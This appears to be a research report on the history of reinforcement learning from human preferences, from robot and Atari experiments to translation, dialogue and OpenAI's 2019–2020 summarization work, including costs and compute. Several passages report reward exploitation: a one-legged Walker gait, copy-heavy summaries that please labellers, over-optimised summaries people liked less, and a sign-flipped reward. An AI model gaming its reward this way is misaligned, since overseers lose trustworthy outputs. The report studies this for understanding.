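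Their approach needs far fewer comparisons because it assumes much more about the reward. The researcher lists the features that might matter, which for a simulated car were keeping to the lane, speed, heading and distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the system has to learn only four weights. It starts with all possible sets of weights and uses each of the person's answers to make some of them less likely. It then looks for the comparison that will rule out the most sets, whichever way the person answers.

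Finding the best question for the car took about 79 seconds, during which the person had to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh cut the average to about 5.5 seconds per question by choosing ten informative, dissimilar questions at a time. Ten people then answered 150 questions each on two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing a ball at a basket.

They also proved a guarantee about how many questions their method needs, part of the theory that developed around learning from preferences over trajectories, or whole sequences of behaviour. Suppose the best possible strategy for choosing questions rules out a certain volume of weightings. With batches of size b, their method rules out at least a fraction 1 − ε of that volume after asking b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For batches of ten and a target of 90 per cent, that is about 23 times as many. The proof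 is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch provide no information. It also ignores several sources of numerical error. The guarantee supports the method in principle but is little help in estimating how many questions a real user would have to answer.

This research is clearly academic work on preferences but is only loosely connected to the 2017 experiments. Bıyık and Sadigh cite Christiano and colleagues mainly to note that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions. They list learning the features as future work, although the 2017 system already learned them.

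The 2017 method required a person to keep giving judgements while the agent trained. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built directly on it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asking whether a ranking made in advance could replace those judgements. Three of the four researchers were at the University of Texas at Austin, and the fourth, Prabhat Nagarajan, worked at the Japanese company Preferred Networks.

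For most of the eight Atari games they tested, the Texas team made 12 recordings of partly trained, mostly poor players and ranked the recordings from worst to best. They cut the recordings into thousands of pairs of short excerpts and trained a reward network to give a higher score to the excerpt from the higher-ranked recording. An agent then trained on that reward with no further human input. It outscored the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that recording's score in four, but it scored zero in the eighth, the adventure game Hero. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and the agent averaged 221, whereas Christiano and colleagues had reported about 50 with plenty of labels. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Texas team used a newer training algorithm and reported the best of three runs.

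The main rankings came from the true scores, but the team also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the recordings. Twelve recordings make 66 pairs, and six people judged each pair, so the team needed about 400 judgements per game instead of several thousand. The majority answers agreed with the true scores only 63 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game, but the agent still beat the best recording in five of the eight games.

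The closest successors to the 2017 system came from the University of California, Berkeley. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aimed to reduce the number of comparisons people had to make by changing how the agent practises. At the start of training an agent moves at random, so its clips all look equally bad and a person's choice between them is nearly meaningless. One of its two changes was to have the agent first explore without feedback, earning an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, so that the first clips were varied enough to judge.

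The second change was to reuse an agent's past experience. The 2017 system used algorithms that learn from an agent's latest behaviour and then discard it. Other algorithms store experience and reuse it, so the agent needs less practice, but the stored rewards become out of date whenever the reward model changes. Lee, Smith and Abbeel recalculated all the stored rewards after each update to the reward model.

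On three simulated walking and running tasks, their agent matched one trained on the true reward after 1,400 synthetic comparisons. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, which still fell short of PPO trained on the true reward when given up to 2,100 comparisons. When they judged the behavior themselves, they taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017. Neither team had a score for backflips, so these counts give only a rough idea of how many fewer comparisons their method needed.

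The most telling experiment used a simulated two-legged robot called Walker. It reached the maximum score by walking on one leg when trained on the benchmark's own reward, but learned to use both legs when trained with 200 human comparisons.

Later that year, the same three researchers and Anca Dragan introduced a benchmark called *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They observed that the field had no commonly adopted benchmark, which made it hard to tell whether a new method was better than an old one. A later review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls B-Pref the first benchmark to allow consistent comparisons without paying for human feedback.

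Their benchmark uses simulated judges with human weaknesses. One judge picks the worse clip by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Another is short-sighted and gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts for about a third as much as the ending. Others choose partly at random, declare ties, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything worthwhile. Both the 2017 method and its Berkeley successor did fairly well when the judge always answered correctly, but often did badly when the judge could make mistakes. The experiments ran on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming.

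In March 2022 *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), by a team led from KAIST, a university in South Korea, reduced the need for labels again. The team let the reward model label extra pairs of clips, but only when the model was at least 99 per cent confident. They also trimmed clips at random to make new training examples, assuming that a person would still prefer the same clip. With a few hundred synthetic comparisons, their agent succeeded almost every time on a robot-arm task where the Berkeley method succeeded about half the time.

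Several of these academics had links to companies. Pieter Abbeel, the senior researcher in the Berkeley group, had previously worked at OpenAI. Honglak Lee, who worked on the KAIST project, held posts at the University of Michigan and LG AI Research. Tencent and the Toyota Research Institute paid for some of the work at Berkeley and Stanford. But none of the projects depended on a company's model, and the experiments were small enough to run without a company's computers.

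### Two readings of the response

Uptake may have been modest because few researchers in the area needed the method. The standard tasks came with rewards. Someone who wanted a high score in Space Invaders could train an agent on the score directly instead of on an imperfect estimate learned from comparisons. Even the researchers who improved the method usually started with a task that had a reward, hid it, and used it to generate the comparisons. Park and colleagues treated an agent trained on the true reward as the upper limit of what they could achieve.

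The slow pace of the work fits this reading. In 2021, Lee, Smith and Abbeel still described the 2017 method as the state of the art for its type of feedback, which suggests that few people had tried to beat it in four years. They also wrote that learning with a human in the loop had not been widely adopted, which they attributed to the effort it required from the human rather than a lack of interest. But they had a reason to emphasize that effort, since they were introducing a method that reduced it. Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2017 that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since labels already cost about as much as compute.

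The late arrival of a benchmark is harder to interpret, because it could be either a cause or a result of how little research there was. Without one, a student who improved the method would have struggled to convince reviewers, which may have discouraged people from trying. However, a busier field would probably have produced a benchmark sooner. Berkeley researchers released an earlier set of tests in 2020, but it covered only simple diagnostic tasks.

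The other reading is that universities responded normally to a single paper and neglected only the work on language. Groups in Texas, California and South Korea, among others, published on learning from preferences between 2018 and 2022, several of them at leading conferences. In robotics, where rewards are hard to write, academics were working on learning from comparisons before they could have reacted to the 2017 results.

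"Normal" is difficult to test, however, because the available counts do not cover follow-up work on similar papers from 2017. Much of the best-known follow-up also depended on two people, Kimin Lee and Abbeel, who worked on all three of the Berkeley and KAIST papers.

The evidence favours a combination of the two readings. Preference learning attracted a steady number of academic specialists, but other reinforcement learning researchers did not adopt it as a tool. Researchers whose tasks already had a score did not need it, which can explain, at least in their case, why it remained a speciality. A shortage of compute or base models cannot explain this, because the experiments needed so little of either.

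That reason applies less to language, where outputs such as summaries have no true score. Researchers working on text therefore had more to gain from human judgements, unless they were content with the automatic measures of quality their field already used.

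## University work on translation, summaries and dialogue, 2017 to 2019

Language researchers could fall back on automatic measures. BLEU, the usual one for translation, scores a machine's output out of 100 by counting how many of its short runs of words also appear in a human reference translation. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both are free to use once someone has written the references, and several groups had already used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. But word overlap is only a rough guide to quality, and references are expensive to write.

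University groups in Heidelberg, Maryland, Darmstadt and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to train language systems on people's reactions. Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and others published work on training translation systems with simulated ratings in 2016, a year before OpenAI and DeepMind announced their results on games.

### Translation from ratings

The translation groups studied what they called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The system shows a user one translation and receives one score. It isn't given a better translation or the scores the user would have given to others.

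In July 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", years before the phrase became a common label. The Maryland team used simulated ratings in their experiments because they wanted to know whether ratings could work before paying for a full user study. To imitate a person's rating, they took each sentence's BLEU score, rounded it to a few levels, added random noise, and made some simulated raters harsh and others generous. They based the noise on real ratings of 7,200 translations, in which a translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person.

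Their translator was a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The team first trained it on about 190,000 translated sentences from TED talks. It then translated roughly 165,000 practice sentences, over 95 per cent of which it had already seen in training, and received one score for each translation. A second network predicted the score, and the algorithm made a translation more probable if its score beat the prediction. With undistorted scores, BLEU on unseen talks rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese. Adding realistic noise to the scores reduced the improvement on the practice sentences by about 30 per cent. At the speed Nguyen and colleagues reported, one pass through the German practice set took about 30 hours, so an academic group could afford the computation.

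Real ratings were worse than the simulated ones. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to about 69,000 product titles translated from English into Spanish. Kreutzer, who was at Heidelberg University, did the work as an intern at eBay. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the customers', and the experts barely agreed with one another. The customers had no instructions, and some may have been rating the photograph, the product or the sale instead of the translation.

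Training directly on the star ratings lowered the translator's BLEU score slightly, from 28.38 to 28.19, and training on randomly shuffled ratings gave the same score. The team raised the score to about 34 by training the model to imitate eBay's existing translations, but randomly chosen translations worked almost as well as five-star ones, so the ratings contributed almost nothing.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When someone typed a Spanish query and clicked on a product, the team rewarded the translation model for using words from the query in the translated product title. A measure of how well titles matched queries rose from 63 per cent with imitation alone to 68 per cent with the reward, although BLEU hardly changed.

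Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then collected ratings more carefully for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Sixteen university students rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 students compared the same translations in pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between students was 0.23 for the five-point ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Adjusting for each student's tendency to rate high or low raised agreement on the five-point ratings to 0.28.

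The Heidelberg team next fitted a reward model to the students' judgements and trained a translator to score well on it, the full sequence that later became standard. To keep the reward model from memorising so few examples, they also trained it on 90,000 other translations labelled with BLEU scores. The translator improved from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU with the marks and to 27.8 with the comparisons. The marks were easier to learn from in Heidelberg, although OpenAI came to prefer comparisons, partly because people's scores were inconsistent.

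In the same experiments, Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students' marks with exact BLEU scores for the same 800 translations, and the result rose by only 0.1, to 28.2. With unlimited exact scores, it reached 32.5. Exact scores have an unfair advantage here because they come from nearly the same measure as the final test. Even so, the shortage of labels seems to have limited the results much more than the students' disagreements did.

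### Summaries and a reward that readers preferred

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes a system for tailoring a summary to one reader. The reader compares 10 to 100 pairs of possible summaries of a set of news articles. The system uses these comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula to rank all the candidates, and a reinforcement learning agent then builds a 100-word summary by picking sentences from the articles. An earlier method used each comparison only once, and on other language tasks it needed hundreds of thousands of answers. Learning a ranking first lets the agent practise on 5,000 summaries without asking the reader for more comparisons.

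The team again simulated the reader, this time with ROUGE. Ten error-free comparisons raised the ROUGE score for single words from 0.372 to 0.410 on one of three test sets, and 100 comparisons raised it only to 0.415. When the simulated reader answered at random 30 per cent of the time, ten comparisons still gave 0.394. Seven people then read summaries on three topics, and all preferred the new method's summaries to those of the older one. The software ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and used no pretrained language model. A longer study, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), included experiments with real users and reported that people could easily give reliable preferences.

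A ranking learned for one set of articles can't be used for another, so Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained a reward model that could score a summary of any news article. They didn't have to collect labels, because other researchers had published ratings of 2,500 summaries in 2018. Five paid workers had rated each summary.

The Darmstadt group's reward model used Google's BERT, an open pretrained model released about a year earlier, to process the article and the summary, with a small trainable network on top. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, against less than 0.3 for ROUGE, which also needs a reference summary. BERT made a large difference, since the same kind of small network reached at most 0.35 with older ways of representing text. The group left BERT's parameters unchanged, partly because they had few ratings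 and partly because fine-tuning it on long articles would have taken too many resources.

They then trained two summarizers on the learned reward. Five readers gave the first an average of 2.52 out of 3 on 30 articles, compared with 2.27 for the best competing system. That system used a different algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The second experiment was a cleaner test because the team replaced the ROUGE reward in an existing system with the learned one. The system's average rating on 20 articles rose from 1.75 to 2.20, and readers rated the new version higher on 75 per cent of the articles.

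The samples are small, but the direction is clear. Meanwhile, the second system's ROUGE score for single words fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Anyone who compared the two versions by ROUGE alone, as was common, would have concluded that Böhm and colleagues had made the system worse.

### Dialogue and the KL penalty

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT built a public website where people could chat with more than 40 models. Over several months, they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. Users could vote a reply up or down but seldom did, so the team calculated a reward from signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful words, long messages and the number of times the user typed "ha". They also rewarded the model for asking questions. The model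 learned from people's reactions, but the researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves instead of fitting a reward model to people's judgements.

They trained new models on the saved conversations alone, so that they could check a model before the public used it. Relying on saved conversations makes reinforcement learning harder. The algorithm estimates the future reward for each of 20,000 possible next words and favours the word with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance, especially for words that rarely appear in the data, and the algorithm gets no new conversations to correct them.

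To keep the model close to ordinary language, the team maximized

E[r] / c − KL(π, ρ)

where E[r] is the average reward, π the model in training, ρ the model before reinforcement learning, and c a constant. Multiplying by c gives E[r] − c · KL(π, ρ), which is the penalized reward that OpenAI adopted for text, with c in place of β. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 words it was allowed, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?". With it, the chatbot produced plausible, polite and cheerful replies. Paid testers gave the penalized models between 2.33 and 2.60 out of 7 for quality, compared with 1.87 for the basic version without a penalty.

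The trained models drew more positive reactions from users, but Jaques and colleagues mention in a footnote that the models' quality ratings were no better than those of the original model before any reinforcement learning. The team blamed the reward, which left out much of what makes a conversation good. The penalty had mostly prevented reinforcement learning from making the models worse. The penalty, which this experiment introduced to dialogue, became one of the most widely used ideas from this academic work.

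### Doubts about reinforcement learning for text

In July 2019, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem questioned whether rewards were responsible even for the small gains in translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, examined REINFORCE, a basic algorithm behind much of this work. It draws an output y from the model and changes the parameters in proportion to

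r(y) · ∇ log p(y)

The second factor is the direction that makes y more probable, and the reward r(y) sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both always receive a reward of 1. Drawing the first word raises its internal score by 0.1 units, and drawing the second lowers the first word's score by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so over many draws the model should learn nothing. But nine draws in ten raise the likely word's score, and a translation model rarely encounters exactly the same context more than a few times, so likely words can become likelier whatever the reward is. This could raise BLEU without the model learning anything from the feedback.

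Choshen and colleagues also simulated how long the algorithm would take to correct a mistake. They gave the right word a reward of 2, other likely words 1 and everything else 0. The right word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In a real translation system, the right word was fourth or lower in about half the cases where the first choice was wrong. Reinforcement learning raised that system's score from 30.31 to 30.73. They concluded that the method was likely to help only when the pretrained model was already nearly correct. This is an early version of the base-model explanation, and they had no need to use it as an excuse for not publishing RLHF papers.

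*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, also described improving strong recent systems with reinforcement learning as difficult, and noted that the BLEU gains Google reported in 2016 had not appeared in human evaluations. Although Wu, Tian and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft found the training unstable, they used it to set a record on a Chinese–English test (*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, 2018).

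Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied two years later in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. When they trained a translation model further on talks it had already learned from, reinforcement learning added only about half a BLEU point. When they trained a general model that had not yet learned from those talks, simulated rewards raised its score from 20.35 to as much as 27.08, and a constant reward added nothing. The reward therefore does matter when the model has something new to learn, which answers the strongest version of the criticism and also explains why so many earlier experiments had found so little benefit.

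### Why few others joined in

Translation researchers could train on reference translations instead of ratings, and this usually worked at least as well. The table gives BLEU scores for both methods. Only the Heidelberg result in the third row used ratings from real people.

| Experiment | Before | Trained on rewards | Trained on references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, German | 24.9 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
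| Nguyen and colleagues, Chinese | 13.7 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, German talks | 27.0 | 28.1 | about 34 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, new subject matter | 20.4 | 27.1 | 29.4 |

The third comparison is uneven because it compares 800 rated translations with 153,000 reference translations. But researchers did face that choice, since references for the common language pairs were already available to download. Ratings would have been most valuable for languages and subjects that lacked references. A translation researcher could reasonably have read these results and decided to work on something else.

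This reason is weaker for summaries. Readers preferred the Darmstadt system, which had learned its reward from 2,500 ratings, even though news datasets contained 287,000 reference summaries. If small gains had been the only obstacle, other researchers should have followed up on this result. But it appeared in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first RLHF experiments on text, so there was little time for an independent academic response.

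Noise made it hard to use the feedback that customers gave for free. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) warns that real-world feedback may be too noisy to learn from, and calls the question of how best to use it "scarcely researched". It also points out that OpenAI's work on summaries and language modelling had not evaluated how reliable its comparisons were.

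Labels collected for the purpose were better, but the academic projects had very few. The 800 translations and 2,500 summaries were equal to about one and four per cent, respectively, of the roughly 60,000 comparisons OpenAI later used for summaries. A research grant could have paid for a set as large as OpenAI's, but that would have been risky when the published gain from human ratings was one BLEU point.

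The Hebrew University criticism came too late to explain why so few researchers worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 and 2018, though it may have discouraged them afterwards. A lack of compute explains little of the early shortage, since the Darmstadt group used a desktop computer and a run in Maryland took 30 hours. It did limit what the Darmstadt group could do with BERT.

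Some of these researchers carried on, but the groups were so small that one person's change of job could interrupt a line of research. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) developed the MIT method further, tested it with ratings from 80 users, and reported a significant improvement over other ways of learning from saved conversations. Kreutzer was still studying rewards for translation in 2021, with a co-author at Heidelberg, but by then she worked at Google Research. Yang Gao, who worked on all three Darmstadt papers, moved to Royal Holloway, University of London, in June 2019.

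The work attracted scientific interest before there was a product to sell. The German Research Foundation helped pay for the projects in Heidelberg and Darmstadt, and the US National Science Foundation supported the one in Maryland. Companies were also interested, since eBay supplied the customer ratings and Facebook already let users rate its translations.

The Heidelberg experiment also shows that academics could start without a large pretrained model, because the team trained a translator on real people's ratings without one. If weak base models explain why universities did little of this research, it must be because training on feedback improved the models of the time too little to be worth the effort. That fits the half-point gains in translation and the chatbot that was no better after training. In Darmstadt, BERT had already improved the reward model, but the summarizers still worked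 mainly by selecting sentences from the article, so the experiment could not show what the same reward would do for a strong pretrained model that wrote its own text.

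## OpenAI's language-model experiments of 2019 and 2020

The Darmstadt work did not show what a learned reward would do for a strong pretrained model that wrote its own text. OpenAI tested this in two sets of experiments. Ziegler and colleagues published the first in September 2019. Stiennon and colleagues published the second in September 2020, using larger models and getting much better summaries.

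OpenAI released part of its work each time, publishing training code for a small model in 2019 and a large set of human comparisons in 2020. A university group could have combined them, so the two years before ChatGPT are a fair test of whether missing inputs kept academics out of this research.

### Style and summaries in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the simpler experiments, they gave it a short passage from a book and had it write several possible next sentences. Contractors from the data-labelling company Scale AI saw four of these at a time and picked the best. Showing four options instead of two made better use of the contractors' time, because they could compare more options after reading the passage once.

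The reward model then needs a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for four options. The probability that a person picks option b is

P(b) = exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4))]

If the options score 2, 1, 1 and 0, people should pick the top one about 53 per cent of the time.

For one task, the contractors picked the most positive and happy continuation, and for another the most vividly descriptive. About 5,000 judgements were enough to tune the model for each task. Three people compared the tuned model's sentences with the untuned model's, and the majority preferred the tuned model for 88 per cent of passages on the happiness task and 86 per cent on the descriptive one. Using 20,000 judgements instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

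The team also trained a model using a free substitute for human judgement, a program that had been trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. People preferred the model trained on human judgements to this one 77 per cent of the time. This was a good result for a university to build on, since it showed that a few thousand labels could beat an automatic measure.

Summaries went less well. With 60,000 judgements for each type of text, the model's summaries beat the human-written references on 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but the researchers found these numbers worrying. The model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent of the time on news.

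Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they copied selectively. The Reddit model began 28 per cent of its summaries with the first three words of the post, but almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". Even so, labellers slightly preferred a program that simply copied the first three sentences.

Copying was an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, and the copying model made no false statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained only on the human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry could quickly check for copied text.

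The labels were also poor. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40 per cent of the time. Random choices would match 25 per cent of the time.

The team blamed much of this on its decision to collect labels while the model trained. By the time Scale AI caught a careless worker, that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model. A fault in one part of the system also stopped everything else. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The labellers had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, and its writing stayed fluent because the reversed penalty still kept it close to ordinary language. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

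A language researcher who read this paper in 2019 had good reason to hesitate. It described a complicated system that needed 60,000 labels and performed worse than copying the first three sentences. Reinforcement learning alone also scored worse than ordinary training on reference summaries by ROUGE, the measure most summarization researchers used. The style results were better, but making sentences happier, unlike summarization, was not an established research problem.

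### Better summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues changed several things at once. They used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the labellers' work.

The researchers put much more effort into selecting and guiding the labellers. New recruits had to pass a paid trial, and a shared chat room let them ask the researchers about difficult cases. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons between two summaries. The researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent, so the remaining disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the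 task.

People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate reference summaries, was preferred 43 per cent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback reached about 70 per cent. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, but it still reached about 65 per cent after an adjustment for length. Both feedback-trained models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although their feedback training had used only Reddit posts.

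This result should have interested universities most, because human feedback had improved the small model more than a tenfold increase in parameters had. Groups that could not afford a large model had a new reason to collect human judgements or use OpenAI's.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

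At these rates, a university that trained a reward model on 8,000 comparisons instead of 64,000, halving the data three times, would have lost roughly 3.3 points of accuracy. Using a model with 774 million parameters instead of 6.7 billion, about three halvings, would have lowered accuracy by roughly 5.6 points. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller did, so a smaller one would have been noticeably worse but still useful.

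Human evaluation is still necessary with a better reward model. OpenAI trained several versions of its summarizer with progressively weaker KL penalties, using an earlier reward model. A little training improved the summaries, but with too much, people liked them less even as the predicted reward kept rising. People therefore had to read the summaries to determine when to stop training.

ROUGE could not replace those readers. Its scores matched labellers' choices about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with feedback.

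### What OpenAI released

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Some of those collected | 64,832 comparisons, plus evaluation data |
| Code | Training code for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using labels collected in advance | Code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, but not for training them |
| Tuned models | Versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 | 1.3-billion-parameter models |
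| Held back | The tuned 774-million-parameter models and the system for collecting labels during training | The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter models |

Researchers could use the 2019 release to try the method but not to repeat the main experiments directly. Its labels compared outputs from the 774-million-parameter model, but its code worked only with the smaller one. OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in August 2019, so the obstacle was the code rather than access to the model.

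The 2020 comparisons were more valuable because OpenAI had paid for thousands of hours of labellers' time. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, 3,000 hours would cost $45,000, not counting the researchers' own time. Stiennon and colleagues found their labelling so expensive that they skipped an obvious test of whether spending the same number of hours writing good example summaries would work as well. Anyone who downloaded the comparisons avoided the largest part of this expense.

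A lack of labels therefore does not explain well why academics did so little work on summaries after September 2020, though it remains a strong explanation for other tasks. The Reddit comparisons did not help researchers who wanted to train a general assistant, and two-thirds of the posts were about relationships. Lambert recalls that even after ChatGPT, open groups could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on data.

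### What a run cost

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to eight GPUs running for 40 days. This excludes training the base model and the reward model.

OpenAI did not report how much compute its smaller model used, but both models trained on one million summaries, so the amount can be estimated from their sizes. If compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters, the 1.3-billion-parameter run needed 320 × 1.3 / 6.7, or about 62 GPU-days. The table applies the same rule to two versions of GPT-2. The prices assume $31.21 an hour for eight Nvidia V100 processors on Amazon's cloud, the rate quoted in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post that reproduces part of the 2019 work.

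| Parameters | GPU-days | Time on four processors | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | about 6 (estimate) | 1.5 days | $550 |
| 774 million | about 37 (estimate) | 9 days | $3,500 |
| 1.3 billion | about 62 (estimate) | 16 days | $5,800 |
| 6.7 billion | about 320 (reported) | 80 days | $30,000 |

The typical academic in the 2024 hardware survey could use four GPUs for days at a time. Five days on four GPUs is 20 GPU-days. The smallest model needs well under that, the 774-million-parameter model needs nearly twice as much, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model needs about three times as much. The largest needs 16 times as much, not counting failed runs, and would not have fit in the memory of a typical academic's GPUs.

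The estimates for small models are probably too low, because small models often leave a GPU partly idle. Hugging Face's attempt at the 2019 summarization task ran on eight GPUs for almost four days, or about 32 GPU-days, and used only about 30 per cent of their capacity. It presumably used the 124-million-parameter model, the only one that OpenAI's public code supports. The 2019 recipe called for twice as many training examples as the 2020 one, so the table's rule gives about 12 GPU-days.

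Finding good settings takes additional computing time. For each reward model, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and between three and ten random starting points. An academic group that had to repeat the reinforcement learning stage five times at 1.3 billion parameters would have used about 310 GPU-days, nearly as much as OpenAI's single large run.

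Much of the research, however, needed no reinforcement learning and took far less compute. Training a reward model on 64,832 comparisons means processing each pair of summaries once, or about 130,000 summaries. PPO trained two networks on each of its million summaries four times, a total of eight million training passes, or about 60 times as many. On this rough count, training a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model took about one GPU-day. A university could have used the released comparisons to study how reward models fail, how much labellers' mistakes matter or which comparisons are worth collecting.

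There was also a cheap way to use a reward model once a group had trained one. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes no further training. It moves the outputs away from the starting model by a KL divergence of

ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 64 summaries shifts the output by a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from the starting model, whereas PPO moved OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18. Best-of-N therefore has a similar but weaker effect. Generating 64 summaries for every post would be too slow for a product, but it would have been fine for a few hundred test posts in a research paper.

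Lack of compute can explain why universities did not repeat the 6.7-billion-parameter experiment, and probably why few tried PPO at 1.3 billion, but not why they published so little on reward models or on small versions of GPT-2. By 2026, even the 6.7-billion-parameter run looked modest by industry standards. Lambert reports that a single test run in research on scaling up reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

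### Whether open models were good enough

In 2020, universities could download two suitable families of models. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters by November 2019. Google had released T5, a model that generates an output text from an input text, in sizes up to 11 billion parameters.

GPT-2 was good enough for the style tasks, since OpenAI had used it for them. Whether it was good enough for summaries depends on what the researcher wanted. The untuned 774-million-parameter model wrote an accurate summary only 6 times in 30. That is poor, but a labeller choosing between samples would often see a real difference in quality, which meets the standard for a capable model set out at the start of this report.

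A harder problem was that GPT-2 could not reliably paraphrase, so copied sentences were the most dependable good answers for reinforcement learning to strengthen. When Ziegler and colleagues trained it on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning, the share of copied sentences in its Reddit summaries fell from 71 per cent to 6 per cent, but only 11 of 30 summaries were accurate.

Better models may therefore have been the main reason for the improvement in 2020. However, Ziegler and colleagues thought poor data was the limiting factor in their work, and the data also improved. OpenAI changed the models and the data together, so its results can't show which mattered more. A university could have investigated this by training GPT-2 on the better comparisons once OpenAI had published them.

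T5 was a stronger candidate than GPT-2 for summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues tested a version trained on news summaries, its output was already better than the human-written references, although it copied a lot from the articles. T5's design differs from GPT-2's, so a group would have had to adapt the published code, and the largest version was too big for most academic hardware. But Google also offered versions with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The lack of an open base model therefore does not explain well why universities neglected RLHF on summaries. It better explains why they neglected RLHF for a general assistant, because neither GPT-2 nor T5 could follow a wide range of instructions well. More suitable open models began to appear in 2021.

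Paul Christiano, who led the 2020 team, has described an earlier failure that supports the base-model explanation. In mid-2017, he and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford built a prototype of RLHF for language with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network then standard for text. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, but the first project was not complete until 2019, after OpenAI had developed GPT-2.

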